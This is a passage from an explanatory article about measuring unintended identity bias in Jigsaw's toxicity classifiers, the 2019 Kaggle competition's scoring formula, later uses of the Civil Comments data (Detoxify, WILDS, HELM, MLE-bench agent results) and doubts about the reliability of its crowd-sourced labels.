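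Suppose a model gives a toxicity score of 0.6 to a harmless comment about gay people and 0.9 to a toxic one. Among comments that do not mention gay people, it gives a harmless one 0.1 and a toxic one 0.5. The toxic comment scores higher in each pair, so an AUC computed separately for each group would be perfect. But the harmless comment about gay people scores higher than the toxic background comment, which lowers the BPSN AUC. Any threshold low enough to flag that toxic comment would also flag the harmless one about gay people.

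Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed a single measure, pinned AUC, calculated on the comments that mention a group plus an equally large sample of all comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed that it can overstate or understate bias when groups differ in their share of toxic comments. For example, if few of the comments that mention a group are harmless, errors on those harmless comments hardly affect the result because they are part of few comparisons. BPSN avoids this problem because all of its harmless comments mention the group.

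### Testing the remedy

Borkan and colleagues used the measures to compare two versions of Perspective API's toxicity model. The first, TOXICITY@1, had the fault, and Jigsaw had trained the later TOXICITY@6 with the remedy of Dixon and colleagues. On the template sentences, BPSN rose sharply for the worst-affected words:

| Word in the sentence | BPSN, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|
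| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A BPSN of 0.43 is worse than guessing, because it means the first model usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" above a toxic sentence about another group. The model scored all sentences containing the four words too high, but it could still tell harmless sentences from attacks when both contained the same word, with a subgroup AUC of at least 0.98 for each word.

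Results on the Civil Comments data were less encouraging. On comments of under 100 characters, the newer model did better for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, little changed. Jigsaw had added most of the new text at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest, so it may not have reduced bias in longer comments. The short comments had also shown more bias initially, which left more room for improvement.

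### The competition's formula

With three measures for each of nine identities, the competition needed a way to combine 27 numbers and the overall AUC into one score. It used

score = ¼ × overall AUC + ¼ × M(subgroup AUC) + ¼ × M(BPSN AUC) + ¼ × M(BNSP AUC)

where M is a power mean over the identities:

M(m) = [(m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) ÷ 9]^(−1/5)

Raising scores between 0 and 1 to the power of −5 before averaging them makes low scores count for much more than high ones. If a model has a BPSN of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.70 for the ninth, the ordinary mean is 0.922. For the power mean, 0.95⁻⁵ is about 1.292 and 0.70⁻⁵ is about 5.950. The average of the nine terms is 1.810, and raising this to the power of −1/5 gives 0.888.

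The formula gives entrants a reason to work on the group their model handles worst. In this example, raising the weakest value from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.020 to the power mean, while raising one of the others from 0.95 to 1.00 adds 0.003. With an ordinary mean, both changes would add the same amount. The incentive is modest because each power mean makes up a quarter of the score, so the gain of 0.020 adds 0.005 to the final score.

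The nine identities were male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. Jigsaw included only identities with more than 500 comments in the two test sets combined, because an AUC based on few comments is unreliable. If the test sets mentioned transgender people at the same rate as the training set, they would contain only about 270 such comments. Entrants therefore gained nothing directly by reducing bias against transgender people, although early models had also overrated the toxicity of harmless comments about them.

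MLE-bench, which uses past Kaggle competitions to test AI agents, applies the same formula but first rounds each prediction to 0 or 1. Rounding discards most of the ranking that AUC measures, so MLE-bench scores are not comparable with those on Kaggle's leaderboard.

### The results

More than 3,000 teams took part. Conversation AI reports that the winners used BERT models and "identity-aware data weighting", in which the identities a comment mentions affect how much it counts in training. Conversation AI does not give the weights, but Vaidya and colleagues used a similar method on the same data. They made harmless comments that mention an identity count three times as much as others, which increased the penalty for wrongly flagging them as toxic. They also trained the model to predict which identities a comment mentions, so that it would learn to separate a comment's subject from its tone.

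The following scores come from CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019), except those for the two single BERT models, which come from Packt's *Transformer-based solution*. The BERT models were late submissions, and their ranks are the approximate places they would have taken.

| Rank | Score |
|---|---|
| 4th | 0.947 |
| About 80th (BERT-Large alone) | 0.944 |
| About 130th (BERT-Small alone) | 0.943 |
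| 208th | 0.942 |
| 1,034th | 0.934 |
| 2,111th | 0.911 |

As in 2018, combining models brought only a small gain. Packt describes a combination of two BERT models with two other language models, XLNet and GPT-2, that scored 0.9466. That score would have placed in the top ten, but it is less than 0.003 higher than the score of BERT-Large alone.

### What the score shows about bias

A model can score higher without being less biased. If it classifies comments more accurately overall, it will usually improve on all four parts of the formula, even if it still treats some groups worse than others. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) compared several models on Civil Comments and found that those with the best subgroup and BPSN AUC were also the most accurate, but were not the best on a measure of bias that does not depend on accuracy. The gap between 0.911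 and 0.947 may therefore reflect BERT's greater overall accuracy more than any reduction in bias.

The separate measures are more informative than the total. In *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models and reported each power mean separately. Their best model, RoBERTa (a version of BERT), had an AUC of 0.982 averaged over six kinds of toxicity. Its power means were 0.960 for BNSP, 0.901 for BPSN and 0.881 for subgroup AUC. The models they compared group by group did worst on comments about Black, homosexual, Muslim and white people. These models still tended to overrate the toxicity of harmless comments about these groups, but the low subgroup AUC shows that, unlike the early model on template sentences, they also had trouble telling harmless comments from toxic ones about the same group. Real comments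 about these groups may be harder for both raters and models to judge.

All three measures can also miss a bias that changes scores without ranking harmless comments above toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues proposed another measure, the average equality gap, which compares harmless comments about a group with other harmless comments. It is 0 if neither kind tends to score higher, and 0.5 if comments about the group always score higher. For template sentences containing "lesbian", TOXICITY@6 had an almost perfect BPSN of 0.98 but a gap of 0.41, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence without it about 91% of the time. A website that sends every comment above a low threshold to a moderator could still delay many more harmless comments about lesbians than about other subjects. The competition's formula did not include this measure.

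The measures also rely on the labels being right, which Borkan and colleagues call a significant assumption. If raters tend to overrate the toxicity of comments about Black people, a model that learns to do the same gets a better score.

Missing identity labels cause a smaller problem. Raters checked only about 22% of the test comments for identities, and the code in Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) treats the rest as mentioning none. If the competition did the same, its background sets included some comments that do mention the group. A model that scores comments too high when they mention the group would also do this to the toxic comments mislabeled as background, which would slightly inflate its BPSN.

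Finally, the measures cover bias against the people a comment mentions, not bias against its writer. A model could score comments about Black people fairly and still give comments by Black writers toxicity scores that are too high, for example because it scores features of their dialect as rude. Fortune (2019) reported on research that found this kind of bias in Perspective API's scores for African-American English. The Civil Comments release cannot be used to test for this bias directly, because it contains no user IDs or other information about who wrote the comments.

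## What have researchers done with the data, and how far do they trust its labels?

The comments and labels stayed online after the competitions ended. Researchers have since used them to train open classifiers, compare models and test AI agents. In all these uses, the raters' judgements count as the right answers, and researchers have examined in several studies whether they should.

### Training open classifiers

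Detoxify, which the company Unitary released in 2020, is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective API, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Unitary trained it on data from three of Jigsaw's Kaggle competitions. One version was trained on the Wikipedia comments and another, called "unbiased", on Civil Comments. Detoxify covers seven languages, while Perspective API covers eighteen. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. The 2018 models had the same problem with profanity.

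Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, compared these classifiers with human labels on 100 texts each from Civil Comments, HateXplain and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The last two are collections of social media posts that other research groups had labelled for offensiveness. The table shows how often each classifier agreed with the original labels. For comparison, the first column of figures shows the agreement if every text were given the more common label.

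| Dataset | Commoner label every time | Detoxify (Wikipedia) | Detoxify (Civil Comments) | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 91% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| HateXplain | 61% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 60% | 56% | 54% | 60% |

On the two datasets that Jigsaw had not labelled, the classifiers did about as well as a program that ignores the text. The samples are small, and "offensive" doesn't mean quite the same as "toxic", so the classifiers may still be useful elsewhere. But the figures show that a high score on Jigsaw's labels is a poor guide to performance on someone else's. The 97% also overstates Detoxify's performance, because the sample came from the comments Unitary had used to train that version.

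### Benchmarks for bias and for language models

In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues included Civil Comments in WILDS, a set of benchmarks that test how well models handle differences between groups or between training and test data. Models classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic, and WILDS reports their accuracy separately for groups such as toxic comments that mention Muslims or non-toxic comments that mention Black people. A standard model classified 92.2% of comments correctly on average but only 56.0% in its worst group. Training that concentrated on the groups with the most errors raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.0% but lowered average accuracy by about two points.

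Average accuracy is misleading here because most comments are harmless, and a model that never flagged anything could still get about nine in ten right. Worst-group accuracy also uses a fixed threshold, so it can reveal inflated scores for a group, which the AUCs in the 2019 competition could miss.

In 2022 HELM, a Stanford project that compares general-purpose language models, asked models whether each of the same comments was toxic. OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, was right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. This result is better evidence about the language models of 2022 than about current ones.

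HELM also used Perspective API to score the toxicity of text the models generated. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that repeated this scoring with a later version of the service and got a different ranking of HELM's 37 models. Jigsaw had retrained the service without giving users a way to keep the old version. The Civil Comments task avoids this problem because its labels don't change.

### Can AI agents win the competitions?

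OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past Kaggle competitions, including Jigsaw's first two, to test how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. An agent receives the task and the data, usually has 24 hours to train models, and submits predictions. It earns a medal if its score would have earned one on the human leaderboard. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of competitions in which the best system earned a medal rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026.

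Agents now score close to the winning team on the 2018 competition. The cut-offs below come from *MLZero* (2025), and the agents' scores come from *Praxist* (2026), *ScienceFlow* (2026) and *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026).

| Entry or cut-off | Score |
|---|---|
| Winning human team | 0.9885 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, in *Praxist* | 0.9883 |
| Praxist with DeepSeek V4 Pro, in *Praxist* | 0.9880 |
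| Gold medal | 0.9874 |
| Silver medal | 0.9867 |
| Mean of three runs in *ScienceFlow* | 0.9865 |
| Agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* | 0.9865 |
| Bronze medal | 0.9864 |
| Median human team | 0.9808 |

ScienceFlow first reached a medal after about three hours on average, and had spent about 15 cents on its language model by then, not counting hardware. The human teams had three months, but they didn't have BERT, which came out later in 2018, or the stronger language models that an agent can now download.

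Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* code page warns that the leaderboard is crowded, and only 0.0010 separates bronze from gold. Praxist's developers also had an advantage over Kaggle entrants. They reported the best test score among all the attempts that passed their checks, while a Kaggle entrant has to choose a final entry without seeing the private leaderboard.

The shift between training and test comments that caused trouble in 2018 seems to remain in MLE-bench's version of the competition, although MLE-bench often makes its test sets by splitting a competition's public training data, which would have removed it. The agent in *Why Solve It Twice?* estimated its score at 0.9925 from the training data but got 0.9865 on the test. A random split would normally produce much closer figures, though the agent may also have tuned its models too closely to its validation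 data.

Agents may also have access to the answers, or at least the methods. The winners' techniques have been public since 2018, and *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) describes MLE-bench as a plausible target for contamination, meaning that a model's training data may include material about the test. Agents that search the web or consult a library of past solutions could also find the winning entry. According to Jin and colleagues, such concerns are one reason MLE-bench's leaderboard has stopped taking new submissions. Their own benchmark includes Jigsaw's 2025 competition on Reddit rules, and agents attempting it may learn only from competitions that it could not have influenced.

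### Why agents seem to fail the 2019 competition

The results for the 2019 competition look much worse. Claude Code scored 0.8635 and Praxist 0.8640, while ScienceFlow averaged 0.8494 and won no medals in its three runs. Even the human team that CLIST lists in 2,111th place scored 0.911.

The main cause is probably MLE-bench's rounding of predictions to 0 or 1. After rounding, a toxic and a harmless comment often have the same score, and AUC counts such a tie as half right. The result simplifies to

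AUC after rounding = ½ × (share of toxic comments flagged + share of harmless comments not flagged)

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.96 and, at a threshold of 0.5, flags 66% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones. After rounding, its AUC is (0.66 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.82. If the agent raises all the scores without changing their order, the model might flag 88% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, which gives 0.89. Kaggle would have scored both sets of predictions at 0.96, but on MLE-bench an agent can gain 0.07 without improving the ranking.

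Rounding lowers the AUC even when the threshold is well chosen. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow bell curves of equal width, rounding reduces an AUC of 0.947 to about 0.87 at best. The fourth-place team in 2019 scored 0.947 on the full formula, so an equally good entry might score around 0.87 on MLE-bench. This conversion is rough because the formula combines 28 AUCs, but it suggests that the agents' models may have been about as good as the leading human entries. The MLE-bench scores are still useful for comparing agents, but not for awarding medals. OpenAI's list of the benchmark's known faults does not include rounding.

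### Four raters or four thousand

The number of raters behind each fractional label in Civil Comments varies enormously. Arhin and colleagues found between 3 and 4,936 per comment in the training set, from a total of 8,899 raters. Their counts give the following picture, leaving out 53 comments with three raters:

| Raters per comment | Share of all comments | Share of these labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
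| 4 | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| 5–10 | 30.0% | 11.4% |
| 11–50 | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| 51–100 | 3.8% | 75.1% |
| More than 100 | 0.07% | 57.9% |

Two comments with the same label can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose five out of ten raters call one comment toxic, and 50 out of 100 call another toxic. Both get a label of 0.5 and count as toxic in the competition. If the raters are a random sample of a larger pool, the share of the pool that would call the first comment toxic could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. For the second, the range is about 40% to 60%. Ten different raters could easily have put the first comment below 0.5. The labels don't include the number of raters, so a model trained on them alone can't account for this difference in reliability.

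The pattern in the table is unlikely to be an accident. Jigsaw may have asked for more ratings when the first few raters disagreed or saw something toxic, which would explain why hardly any comments with four raters have a toxic label. If so, the extra ratings went mostly to the comments that needed them. About 44% of the toxic comments have more than 50 raters. The few comments with over a thousand raters may have been test questions, which many raters see. But just over half of the toxic comments have only five to ten raters, so sampling error still matters for many of the comments that the models are meant to find.

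The five researchers also relabelled 100 of the comments themselves. When they judged comments by meaning rather than by particular words, a majority of the five agreed with the original label in 92 cases. The original raters had labelled nine of the comments toxic, and the published totals imply that the researchers called only four of these offensive. The researchers also called two comments offensive that the original raters had not labelled toxic. Nine comments are too few to estimate an error rate, but the 92% agreement clearly depends on the many comments that nobody would object to.

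### Disagreement that more raters would not remove

More ratings make the fraction more precise, but they don't make people agree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) separates two reasons why raters differ. Some raters are careless or undecided and would answer differently if they saw the same comment again. Others have a stable opinion that differs from the majority's. The researchers estimated how consistent raters are with themselves, used this to remove the first kind of disagreement, and compared a model's predictions with each rater's stable opinion instead of the majority vote. On a comment toxicity task, the model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

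Even a perfect model of the majority's view would lose points here because, as with the paired comparisons of 2021–22, no single answer can match raters who disagree. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model had learned the majority's view badly. Whether 0.95 or 0.73 is the better figure depends on what the model is for. A website that wants to apply one rule to everybody may reasonably care about the majority and use the 0.95, but that figure is little help to a user who thinks the rule is wrong.

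Majority labels also depend on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal and colleagues had three groups of Americans re-rate the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control group as neither. Many of the comments mentioned African American or LGBTQ people, and the raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they rated those comments.

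A majority vote hides such differences when one group is small. If a tenth of the raters belong to a minority, a comment with ten raters will get on average one minority vote, which the other nine can easily outvote. Arhin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where white raters supplied 80% of the judgements. Black raters disagreed with the final label in 17.4% of cases and white raters in 12.2%. Some gap would be expected even without any special sensitivity to the subject, because the larger group has more influence on the label.

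Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group's ratings. This makes clear whose ratings each model reflects, but someone still has to decide which model to use for which comments. A rater's identity is also only a rough guide to their views, since members of the same group often disagree about what is offensive.

### Does agreement with the labels show that they are right?

Jigsaw's instructions to raters are looser than its published definition of toxicity, so using more raters or different ones would not remove the mismatch. Raters who follow the instructions can label a rude remark "toxic" even if it would make nobody leave the discussion, although that label is wrong under the definition.

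Hartmann and colleagues argue that ordinary tests can't detect a problem like this. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, 83 of which treated it mainly as a model to compare with others. When these comparisons used a toxicity benchmark, its labels usually came from the same scheme as Perspective's training data. A model can then score high by learning to answer as Jigsaw's raters did, even if their answers don't measure toxicity as Jigsaw defines it, because a flaw in the instructions would affect the training and test labels alike.

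The same argument applies to the Kaggle competitions and to Detoxify's results on their data. The scores still have some value, because a model that fails to reproduce the labels is unlikely to measure toxicity well, and one that succeeds may be useful to a moderator who shares the raters' standards. But evidence that the labels are right has to come from something other than the scores, such as what readers do after seeing a toxic comment.

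Some evidence of that kind casts doubt on the definition. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and research on Twitter in which toxic conversations tended to produce larger trees of replies. These findings undermine the idea that a rater can tell from the text alone whether "people" will leave a discussion, since the same comment may repel one reader and draw in another. Toxicity may still drive some people away. A feed could keep most of its users engaged while a smaller number leave, and a talk page or news site may work differently from a social network.

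Raters also labeled replies in Civil Comments without seeing the comment being answered, so they could not always tell an attack from a quotation of one, or an insult from a joke between friends. A model trained on these labels learns to judge comments the same way.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw's unusual openness made their criticism easier. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and its own tests for bias, and held a public competition on a fault in its product. Less is known about the faults of closed competitors, so the amount of criticism isn't evidence that Jigsaw's work was worse.

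### What remains after Perspective API closes

Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026, citing lower demand for a separate tool of this kind as one reason, and will not help users move to another service. After that, researchers will no longer be able to repeat a study by sending the same comments to the API, although unannounced retraining had already made exact repetition unreliable.

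The closure doesn't stop researchers from training models on the comments or debating the labels. Anyone may keep and redistribute the public-domain Civil Comments data, and copies exist outside Jigsaw's control, including one on Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* page.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets to preserve some of the service's behaviour. The archive contains record identifiers, scores and details of the queries, but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can compare a new classifier with Perspective API on these texts, but nobody will be able to get scores for new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave to raters.
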